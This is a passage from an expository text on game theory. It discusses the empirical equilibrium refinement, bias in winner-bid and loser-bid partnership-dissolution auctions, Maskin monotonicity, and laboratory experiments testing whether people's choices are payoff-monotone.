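Velez and Brown call the width of the Nash range, v_h/2 − v_l/2, the equity surplus. It is the amount left to divide after each partner receives half of his or her own value. The table shows how the winner-bid auction divides it when Helen's value stays at 200 and Leo's varies.

| Leo's value | Nash range | Surviving prices | Helen's smallest share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
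| 4 | 2 to 100 | 2 to 50 | 51% |
| 40 | 20 to 100 | 20 to 50 | 63% |
| 74 | 37 to 100 | 37 to 50 | 79% |
| 100 | 50 to 100 | 50 to 60 | 80% |
| 160 | 80 to 100 | 80 to 84 | 80% |
| 196 | 98 to 100 | 98 | 100% |

When Leo's value is low, few possible bids lie below the range, so there are fewer alternatives to the bid that keeps the price up. Once his value exceeds three eighths of Helen's, Helen gets at least about four fifths of the surplus. In the loser-bid auction, Leo's share has the same lower limits, but they depend on the gap between v_h/2 and the maximum bid.

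The bias vanishes when the partners have equal values, because the range then contains a single price and each partner gets half the value in every equilibrium. The theory also predicts no bias when the price is the average of the two bids, a rule the company Fair Outcomes uses in its buy-sell service. In that auction, if ties go to Helen, equal bids at any price in the range form a strict equilibrium, and strict equilibria always survive.

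The size of the bias depends on details that an arbitrator might think harmless. If the arbitrator refused bids below 50 in the winner-bid auction, the bids from 23 to 49 would disappear, and the argument would no longer exclude prices up to 75. This is another form of the earlier problem of redundant actions. The tie rule also matters. If Helen wins ties, cutting her bid below Leo's loses her the whole business instead of half of it on average. Leo's threat then costs her about twice as much, so he needs to make it only about half as often, and the upper limit rises from 60 to 66.

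The direction of the bias is more robust. Suppose the weaker condition with parameter m requires only that an action at least as good as another be played at least half as often. If a coin toss breaks ties, weak dominance alone still keeps the winner-bid price in the example at or below 75 and the loser-bid price at or above 75. Velez and Brown leave open how far m can fall in general before the two auctions' prices overlap.

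### The partnership experiment

Brown and Velez (2019), in *Empirical bias and efficiency of alpha-auctions*, tested these predictions with 246 undergraduates at Texas A&M University. They ran four sessions each of the winner-bid, average-bid and loser-bid auctions, with 40 rounds per session. In every round the computer formed new pairs at random and assigned one member of each pair the higher value. Both members saw both values. The loser also received an item, which both members valued equally, so that nobody would bid merely for the pleasure of winning. Before confirming a bid, participants could enter a guess about the other person's bid and see what would happen.

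The table gives average payoffs minus the amount each partner could secure, as a share of the equity surplus. In each round, the two partners' shares add up to 1 when the higher-value partner gets the object and to −1 otherwise.

| Auction | Higher-value partner | Lower-value partner | Object goes to higher-value partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-bid | 0.41 | 0.12 | 76.4% |
| Average-bid | 0.22 | 0.22 | 71.7% |
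| Loser-bid | −0.03 | 0.34 | 65.5% |

The winner-bid auction favoured the higher-value partner in all four of its sessions, and the loser-bid auction favoured the lower-value partner in all four sessions. Of the 164 participants in these two auctions, 134 earned more in the role that, according to the theory, their auction favours.

Admissibility predicts the same direction, so this result can't separate the two theories, but the size of the bias is more informative. When the higher-value partner got the object, the price was on average 17% of the way up the range in the winner-bid auction and 88% in the loser-bid auction. Admissibility predicts 0% and 100%. In half of the rounds of one winner-bid session, the range was 10 to 110, and the higher-value partners bid about 30 on average, although the undominated price is 10. Brown and Velez suggest that occasional higher bids from the lower-value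 partners kept the higher-value partners from bidding lower.

However, these rounds are a weak test of the upper limit. Few bids lay below the range, and ties went to the higher-value partner, so payoff monotonicity allowed prices up to 73. In other rounds, play was often far from any equilibrium. When the range ran from 100 to 120, higher-value partners in the winner-bid auction bid only about 89 on average. Over all rounds, the higher-value partner got the object at a price inside the range 64% of the time in the winner-bid auction, 60% in the average-bid auction and 46% in the loser-bid auction.

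Brown and Velez could not test payoff monotonicity in full, because a game with 451 possible bids has more than 100,000 pairs of bids to compare. Instead, they checked whether better bids were more common. In all twelve sessions, the bids people made had higher expected payoffs on average than the bids nobody made. Higher-value partners in the winner-bid auction chose from the best 5% of bids about 45% of the time.

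Bidders' preference for round numbers clearly violated the condition. Brown and Velez estimate that bidders were nearly six times as likely to choose a multiple of five as another bid with the same expected payoff, and even more likely to choose multiples of ten and fifty. This habit does not necessarily remove the bias. If Helen and Leo used only multiples of five, there would be fewer competing bids, but each cut in Helen's bid would also be larger, and the highest surviving price would still be 60. A mixture of habits is harder to assess, because a favourite round number just below the price could support a higher price than the theory allows.

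No theory had predicted that the winner-bid auction would most often give the object to the right person. Brown and Velez suspect that participants understood it better because it resembles a familiar kind of auction. They conclude that an arbitrator choosing among the three auctions should never use the loser-bid one. This conclusion is too strong if the arbitrator wants to help the lower-value partner, who earned more in that auction than in the other two, even though it often gave the object to the wrong person.

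### Maskin monotonicity

A designer who treats every Nash equilibrium as possible has to accept the whole range of prices, whatever mechanism she uses, because Nash outcomes satisfy Maskin monotonicity. This means that a Nash outcome remains one when preferences change without making any alternative more attractive to anybody relative to it. Before the change, no player could reach an outcome she liked better by changing only her own behaviour. This is still true afterwards, so the same behaviour is still an equilibrium.

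For example, suppose a mechanism has an equilibrium in which Helen buys the business for 75 when both partners value it at 150. Each gets 75, which seems fair. Now raise Helen's value to 200 and lower Leo's to 100. Helen has even more reason to buy at 75, and Leo to sell, so 75 remains an equilibrium price. The same argument, starting from other equal values between 100 and 200, shows that every other price from 50 to 100 is also an equilibrium price when Helen's value is 200 and Leo's is 100. A designer who insists on fairness between partners with equal values therefore loses control over how partners with different values divide the surplus.

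Velez and Brown prove a more general version that allows for mixed strategies. Suppose that, whatever the partners' values, a mechanism has at least one Nash equilibrium that gives the object to the partner who values it more and leaves neither partner envious. For Helen and Leo, it must then also have an efficient equilibrium that pays Leo between 50 and 51. No such mechanism can guarantee him half the surplus in every Nash equilibrium, but the loser-bid auction guarantees him four fifths of it in every empirical equilibrium.

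Empirical equilibrium escapes the restriction because a change in preferences can leave every best response intact and still change how often players must use other actions. In the winner-bid auction, a price of 60 survives when Leo values the business at 100. If his value falls to 40, he has even more reason to take 60 and leave the business to Helen, so Maskin monotonicity requires the outcome to remain possible. It is still a Nash outcome, but all 60 bids from 0 to 59 now do at least as well for him as 59, so he bids 59 with probability at most 1/60. Helen's value has not changed, and she still needs him to bid 59 at least one time in 41, so the price of 60 no longer survives.

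Velez and Brown conclude that an arbitrator who wants to help people with lower values could choose the loser-bid auction, and that an arbitrator who must treat both sides alike could face a legal challenge for using either auction. She could not defend her choice by pointing to the auction's many unbiased Nash equilibria, because people whose choices are payoff-monotone would not approach them.

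Both consequences depend on play getting close to equilibrium. In the experiment, lower-value partners in the loser-bid auction gained about a third of the surplus on average, well short of four fifths, mainly because the object so often went to the partner who valued it less. The participants had 40 rounds of practice, whereas most couples and business partners would use such an auction only once.

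## Laboratory tests of payoff monotonicity

Velez and Brown's test assumes that people choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often. People don't have to calculate those payoffs exactly to do this, as Sandomirskiy and colleagues point out about a closely related condition. Experimenters can check whether people choose this way, but the check is least reliable near a Nash equilibrium, where the refinement relies on it.

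### Comparing choices with payoffs

The experimenter calculates what each action would have earned on average against the other side's actual choices, then checks whether the more popular actions had higher averages.

Bland and Turocy reproduce data from an experiment by Ochs (1995) that show how this can fail. Player 1 gets 4 from (U, L) and 1 from (D, R), player 2 gets 1 from either (U, R) or (D, L), and all other payoffs are zero. In the only Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses U half the time and player 2 chooses L a fifth of the time. The payoff differences below follow from the observed frequencies.

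| Rounds | Share of U | U's payoff minus D's | Share of L | L's payoff minus R's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 0.83 | 36.6% | −0.05 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 0.97 | 39.3% | −0.15 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 0.51 | 30.2% | −0.22 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 0.43 | 28.5% | 0.09 |

In the last four rounds, both players chose the worse action more often than the better one, although play was closer to the equilibrium than in any earlier block. But these are violations of payoff monotonicity only if the true frequency of U was below one half. If it was 51%, U was more common than D, as monotonicity requires, and R paid more than L. For the observed 45.5% to lie two standard errors below one half, the experimenter would need about 490 independent choices, or more than 120 people in player 1's role for four rounds.

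Weakly dominated actions raise the same problem. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 3, a1 has a higher payoff than a2 only when player 2 mistakenly chooses b2. If she does so once in 200 choices, a sample of 100 choices will contain no mistake about 61% of the time. The estimated payoffs of a1 and a2 are then equal, and a mechanical test would show a violation unless people chose both equally often.

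Pooling data from different people can also mislead. If everyone faces the same opponents and each person's choices are payoff-monotone, the pooled choices are too, but this can fail when opponents differ between sessions. Suppose that T yields 3 against L and nothing against R, while B always yields 1. In one session, opponents choose L 90% of the time, so T yields 2.7 on average, and people choose T 60% of the time. In another session of the same size, opponents choose L 10% of the time, so T yields 0.3 on average, and people choose T 10% of the time. Choices are payoff-monotone in each session. In the pooled data, however, T yields 1.5 on average, more than B, but people choose it only 35% of the time.

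Pooling can also hide failures of payoff monotonicity. If 60% of people always choose the better of two actions and 40% always choose the worse, the average is payoff-monotone even if nobody responds to payoffs. The refinement requires only the average to be payoff-monotone, but an average produced this way may stop being so when the game changes.

### Choices and beliefs in the M equilibrium experiments

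Goeree and Louis tested their theory in sessions of 16 people, with 8 rounds of each two-action game and 15 rounds of each three-action game. Participants met a new opponent in every round of a game. They chose an action, stated the percentage chance that the opponent would choose each action, and then saw what the opponent had done. The computer paid them for either their choice or their stated belief, selected at random.

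Five of the games were versions of matching pennies with the same best responses. They share a Nash equilibrium in which the row player chooses A a sixth of the time and the column player chooses it half the time. In payoff-monotone play, the row player chooses A between a sixth and half of the time, and the column player chooses it at most half the time. Average choices fell within these limits in all five games but were far from the equilibrium. Goeree and Louis report very similar results for the last round alone, so eight rounds of experience did not bring play much closer to equilibrium. On average, 65% of choices were best responses to the players' stated beliefs, which were wrong in every game.

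Two of the three-action games again had the same best responses and a single Nash equilibrium. Across 480 choices in each, average play was payoff-monotone in the first game but not in the second. Goeree and Louis sorted the beliefs stated in the second game into seven clusters and averaged the choices that went with each. In five clusters, the average choices were in or very near the region that matched the beliefs, which suggests that different people expected different patterns of play. This may explain why average play across all the clusters wasn't payoff-monotone, but the refinement's premise concerns that overall average, so it still fails in this game.

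Another of their games, originally from Kohlberg and Mertens, bears directly on weak dominance. Each player's own payoffs are as follows, with her action in the row:

| | R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 120 | 90 | 60 |
| **B** | 60 | 90 | 60 |
| **Y** | 120 | 90 | 30 |

The game has six pure-strategy Nash equilibria. R weakly dominates both other actions, but five of these equilibria use B or Y. Velez and Brown's test rejects those five and keeps (R, R), along with the equilibria in which one player always chooses R while the other mixes R with Y, choosing Y at most half the time. In 240 choices, average play was close to R. Admissibility predicts this too, so the result counts against treating every Nash equilibrium as plausible but can't distinguish between the two refinements.

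### Monotone play and equilibrium play

People's choices can be payoff monotone without being close to an equilibrium, and the reverse is also possible. *S Equilibrium* reports choices in three symmetric games that illustrate both cases. The reported shares determine the expected payoffs.

| Game | Shares of R, B and Y | Expected payoffs of R, B and Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7%, 71%, 22% | 88.1, 124.5, 105.2 |
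| 2 | 6%, 88%, 6% | 77.0, 95.2, 95.2 |
| 3 | 14%, 38%, 48% | 61.2, 59.2, 66.0 |

In Game 1, players chose strategies with higher payoffs more often, so play was payoff-monotone. But in the only Nash equilibrium everybody chooses R, and only 7% of players chose it. No refinement of Nash equilibrium could have predicted this behaviour.

Game 2 is more troubling for the refinement. These are each player's own payoffs:

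| | R | B | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **R** | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| **B** | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| **Y** | 80 | 100 | 40 |

Almost everybody chose B, so play was close to the Nash equilibrium (B, B), which is not an empirical equilibrium. B pays more than Y only if the opponent chooses R more often than Y. But when most people choose B, Y pays about 20 more than R, so a payoff-monotone opponent chooses Y at least as often as R. The only empirical equilibrium is (Y, Y). For a similar reason, (B, B) is not proper, though it is perfect because B is undominated.

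However, the test rejects (B, B) only narrowly. The weaker version of payoff monotonicity, with parameter m, lets opponents choose Y slightly less often than R, so (B, B) survives for every m below 1. If Game 2 had 120 observations, the number given for Game 1, about seven people chose each of R and Y, and a single changed choice would have put R ahead. Limits that come from weak dominance are much more robust. With m at 0.9, the maximum probability of a dominated action rises only from 50% to 53%. The exclusion of (B, B) deserves far less confidence because it depends on which of two rare mistakes is more common.

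In Game 3, people chose the best action most often, but they chose B nearly three times as often as R, although R's payoff was 2 higher. The only payoff-monotone behaviour in this game is to choose all three actions equally often, and the observed choices differed significantly from that.

### Two hundred games per person

Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected far more data per person. In Vienna, 100 people each played 200 games of matching pennies in a fixed role. Player 1 gets m1 euros if both players choose action 0, €16 if both choose action 1, and €8 otherwise. Player 2 gets m2 euros if she chooses 0 and player 1 chooses 1, €16 if she chooses 1 and player 1 chooses 0, and €8 otherwise. Both m1 and m2 ranged from €10 to €48, and each person received the earnings from one randomly selected game.

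Hoelzemann and colleagues test whether people respond to payoffs in the same way across games. If player 2 chooses 0 with probability p, action 0 pays player 1 m1 × p − 8 more than action 1. This advantage is €4 when m1 is 16 and p is 3/4, or when m1 is 24 and p is 1/2. A risk-neutral player whose errors have the same distribution in every game must therefore choose action 0 equally often in both cases. The test also allows for people who value money differently and for errors of almost any form, including errors that favour one action.

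With 10,000 choices in each role, the test rejects QRE for the population as a whole under every set of assumptions. For individuals, it rejects a stable response for 70% of people under risk neutrality and logit errors, for about 50% when one of these assumptions is relaxed, and for 30% when both are. Even the 30% is probably too high, because in simulations with 200 choices per player, the test wrongly rejected between 8% and 13% of players who did respond in the assumed way. The flexible model also fits well, achieving more than 90% of a purely descriptive curve's improvement over random choice.

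Rejecting a stable response is not the same as rejecting payoff monotonicity. A person who always favours the better action, but more sharply in some games than in others, can fail a test for a stable response, while someone with a fixed preference for one position on the screen can pass it despite choosing the worse action more often than the better one in many games. Hoelzemann and colleagues estimate that people overvalued the action at the top of the screen by about €3. Their regression of choices on the two rewards implies that when both are €30, player 2 chooses action 0 only 46% of the time, although it pays about €2.40 more than action 1. The same reversal occurs whenever the two rewards are equal and between €16 and €46. These violations of payoff monotonicity are too large to dismiss as near-ties.

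### Wrong beliefs and limited reasoning

People may also choose sensibly given their beliefs about the opponent but hold the wrong beliefs. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward 2019, revised 2024) reports an experiment in which 164 students played six games like Ochs's and learned no results until the end. A group of 110 stated their beliefs about the opponent five times for each game. They chose the action that was better under their stated beliefs 64% of the time in one role and 85% in the other. But their beliefs were biased, and the highest and lowest beliefs a person stated for the same game differed by 23 percentage points on average. Even so, choices made before anyone was asked about beliefs departed significantly from payoff monotonicity in only one of the six games.

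Friedman and Ward also found that asking participants to state their beliefs changed how those in one role played. Goeree and Louis asked for beliefs in every round, so their participants may have thought harder about their opponents than people normally do.

Experience doesn't reliably correct beliefs. Goeree and Louis's participants saw an opponent's choice after every round and still held wrong beliefs, and the same happened in repeated games, according to their survey of earlier experiments. But wrong beliefs have little effect on the limit on dominated actions. In the entry game, an incumbent who puts the chance of entry at 20% when it is 1% still concludes that acquiescing is better than fighting. She can favor fighting only if she is certain that nobody will enter. If many incumbents were that certain, even the pure threat (Out, Fight) could persist. Wrong beliefs more easily overturn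 exclusions like that of (B, B) in Game 2, where average stated beliefs of 25% on R and 23% on Y were just enough to make B the best choice.

Limited depth of reasoning is one source of such certainty. In level-k models, a level-0 player chooses at random, and a player at each higher level best responds to the level below. With g = 1 and l = 3 in the entry game, a level-1 entrant expects incumbents to fight half the time and stays out. A level-2 incumbent therefore expects no entry, so her two plans give her the same payoff. If such incumbents divide evenly between the plans, they fight no more than half the time and the limit holds, but it fails if they all choose to fight.

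Feedback should weaken this cause, because people who can see what others do don't have to deduce it. Depth of reasoning also can't explain everything. *S Equilibrium* compares two three-player games for which level-k makes the same predictions. People's beliefs were about the same in both games, but their choices differed significantly.

### Labels and tastes

A preference for the action at the top of the screen distorts results most near dominated equilibria, where the dominated action earns almost as much as the action that dominates it but the habit is just as strong. In the entry game with g = 3 and l = 1, where the test excludes deterrence, habit alone might make fighting common enough to keep entrants out if Fight is at the top and entry is rare. Putting Acquiesce at the top could instead eliminate deterrence equilibria that the test keeps when l is greater than g.

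Practice does not seem to remove such habits quickly. The €3 estimate covers all 200 games, but it doesn't show whether the bias was fading. Bidders in the partnership experiment favoured round numbers across 40 rounds.

A different correction is needed when players care about other people's payoffs. Goeree and Louis recalculated their two troublesome three-action games with a preference model by Charness and Rabin. In their version, a person who is ahead gives the other's payoff a weight of one third, and a person who is behind gives it −1/7. Choices and beliefs then matched almost perfectly in every cluster. The weights add flexibility, so the improvement would be more convincing if the same weights also predicted choices in new games.

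Even a small concern for what the other player gets can completely change which equilibria survive. In the game with payoffs of 2 and 3, player 1 gets 2 from either action when player 2 chooses b1, but a2 gives player 2 an extra 1. With the weight of −1/7, a2 is worth only 1.86 to player 1, so the tie disappears, along with every equilibrium that uses a2. If player 1 is slightly generous instead, a2 becomes the only best response to b1, and the unique equilibrium is (a2, b1), which the test rejects when payoffs are measured only in money. Player 1 can learn from experience how often player 2 chooses b1, but this gives player 1 no reason to stop caring what player 2 gets.
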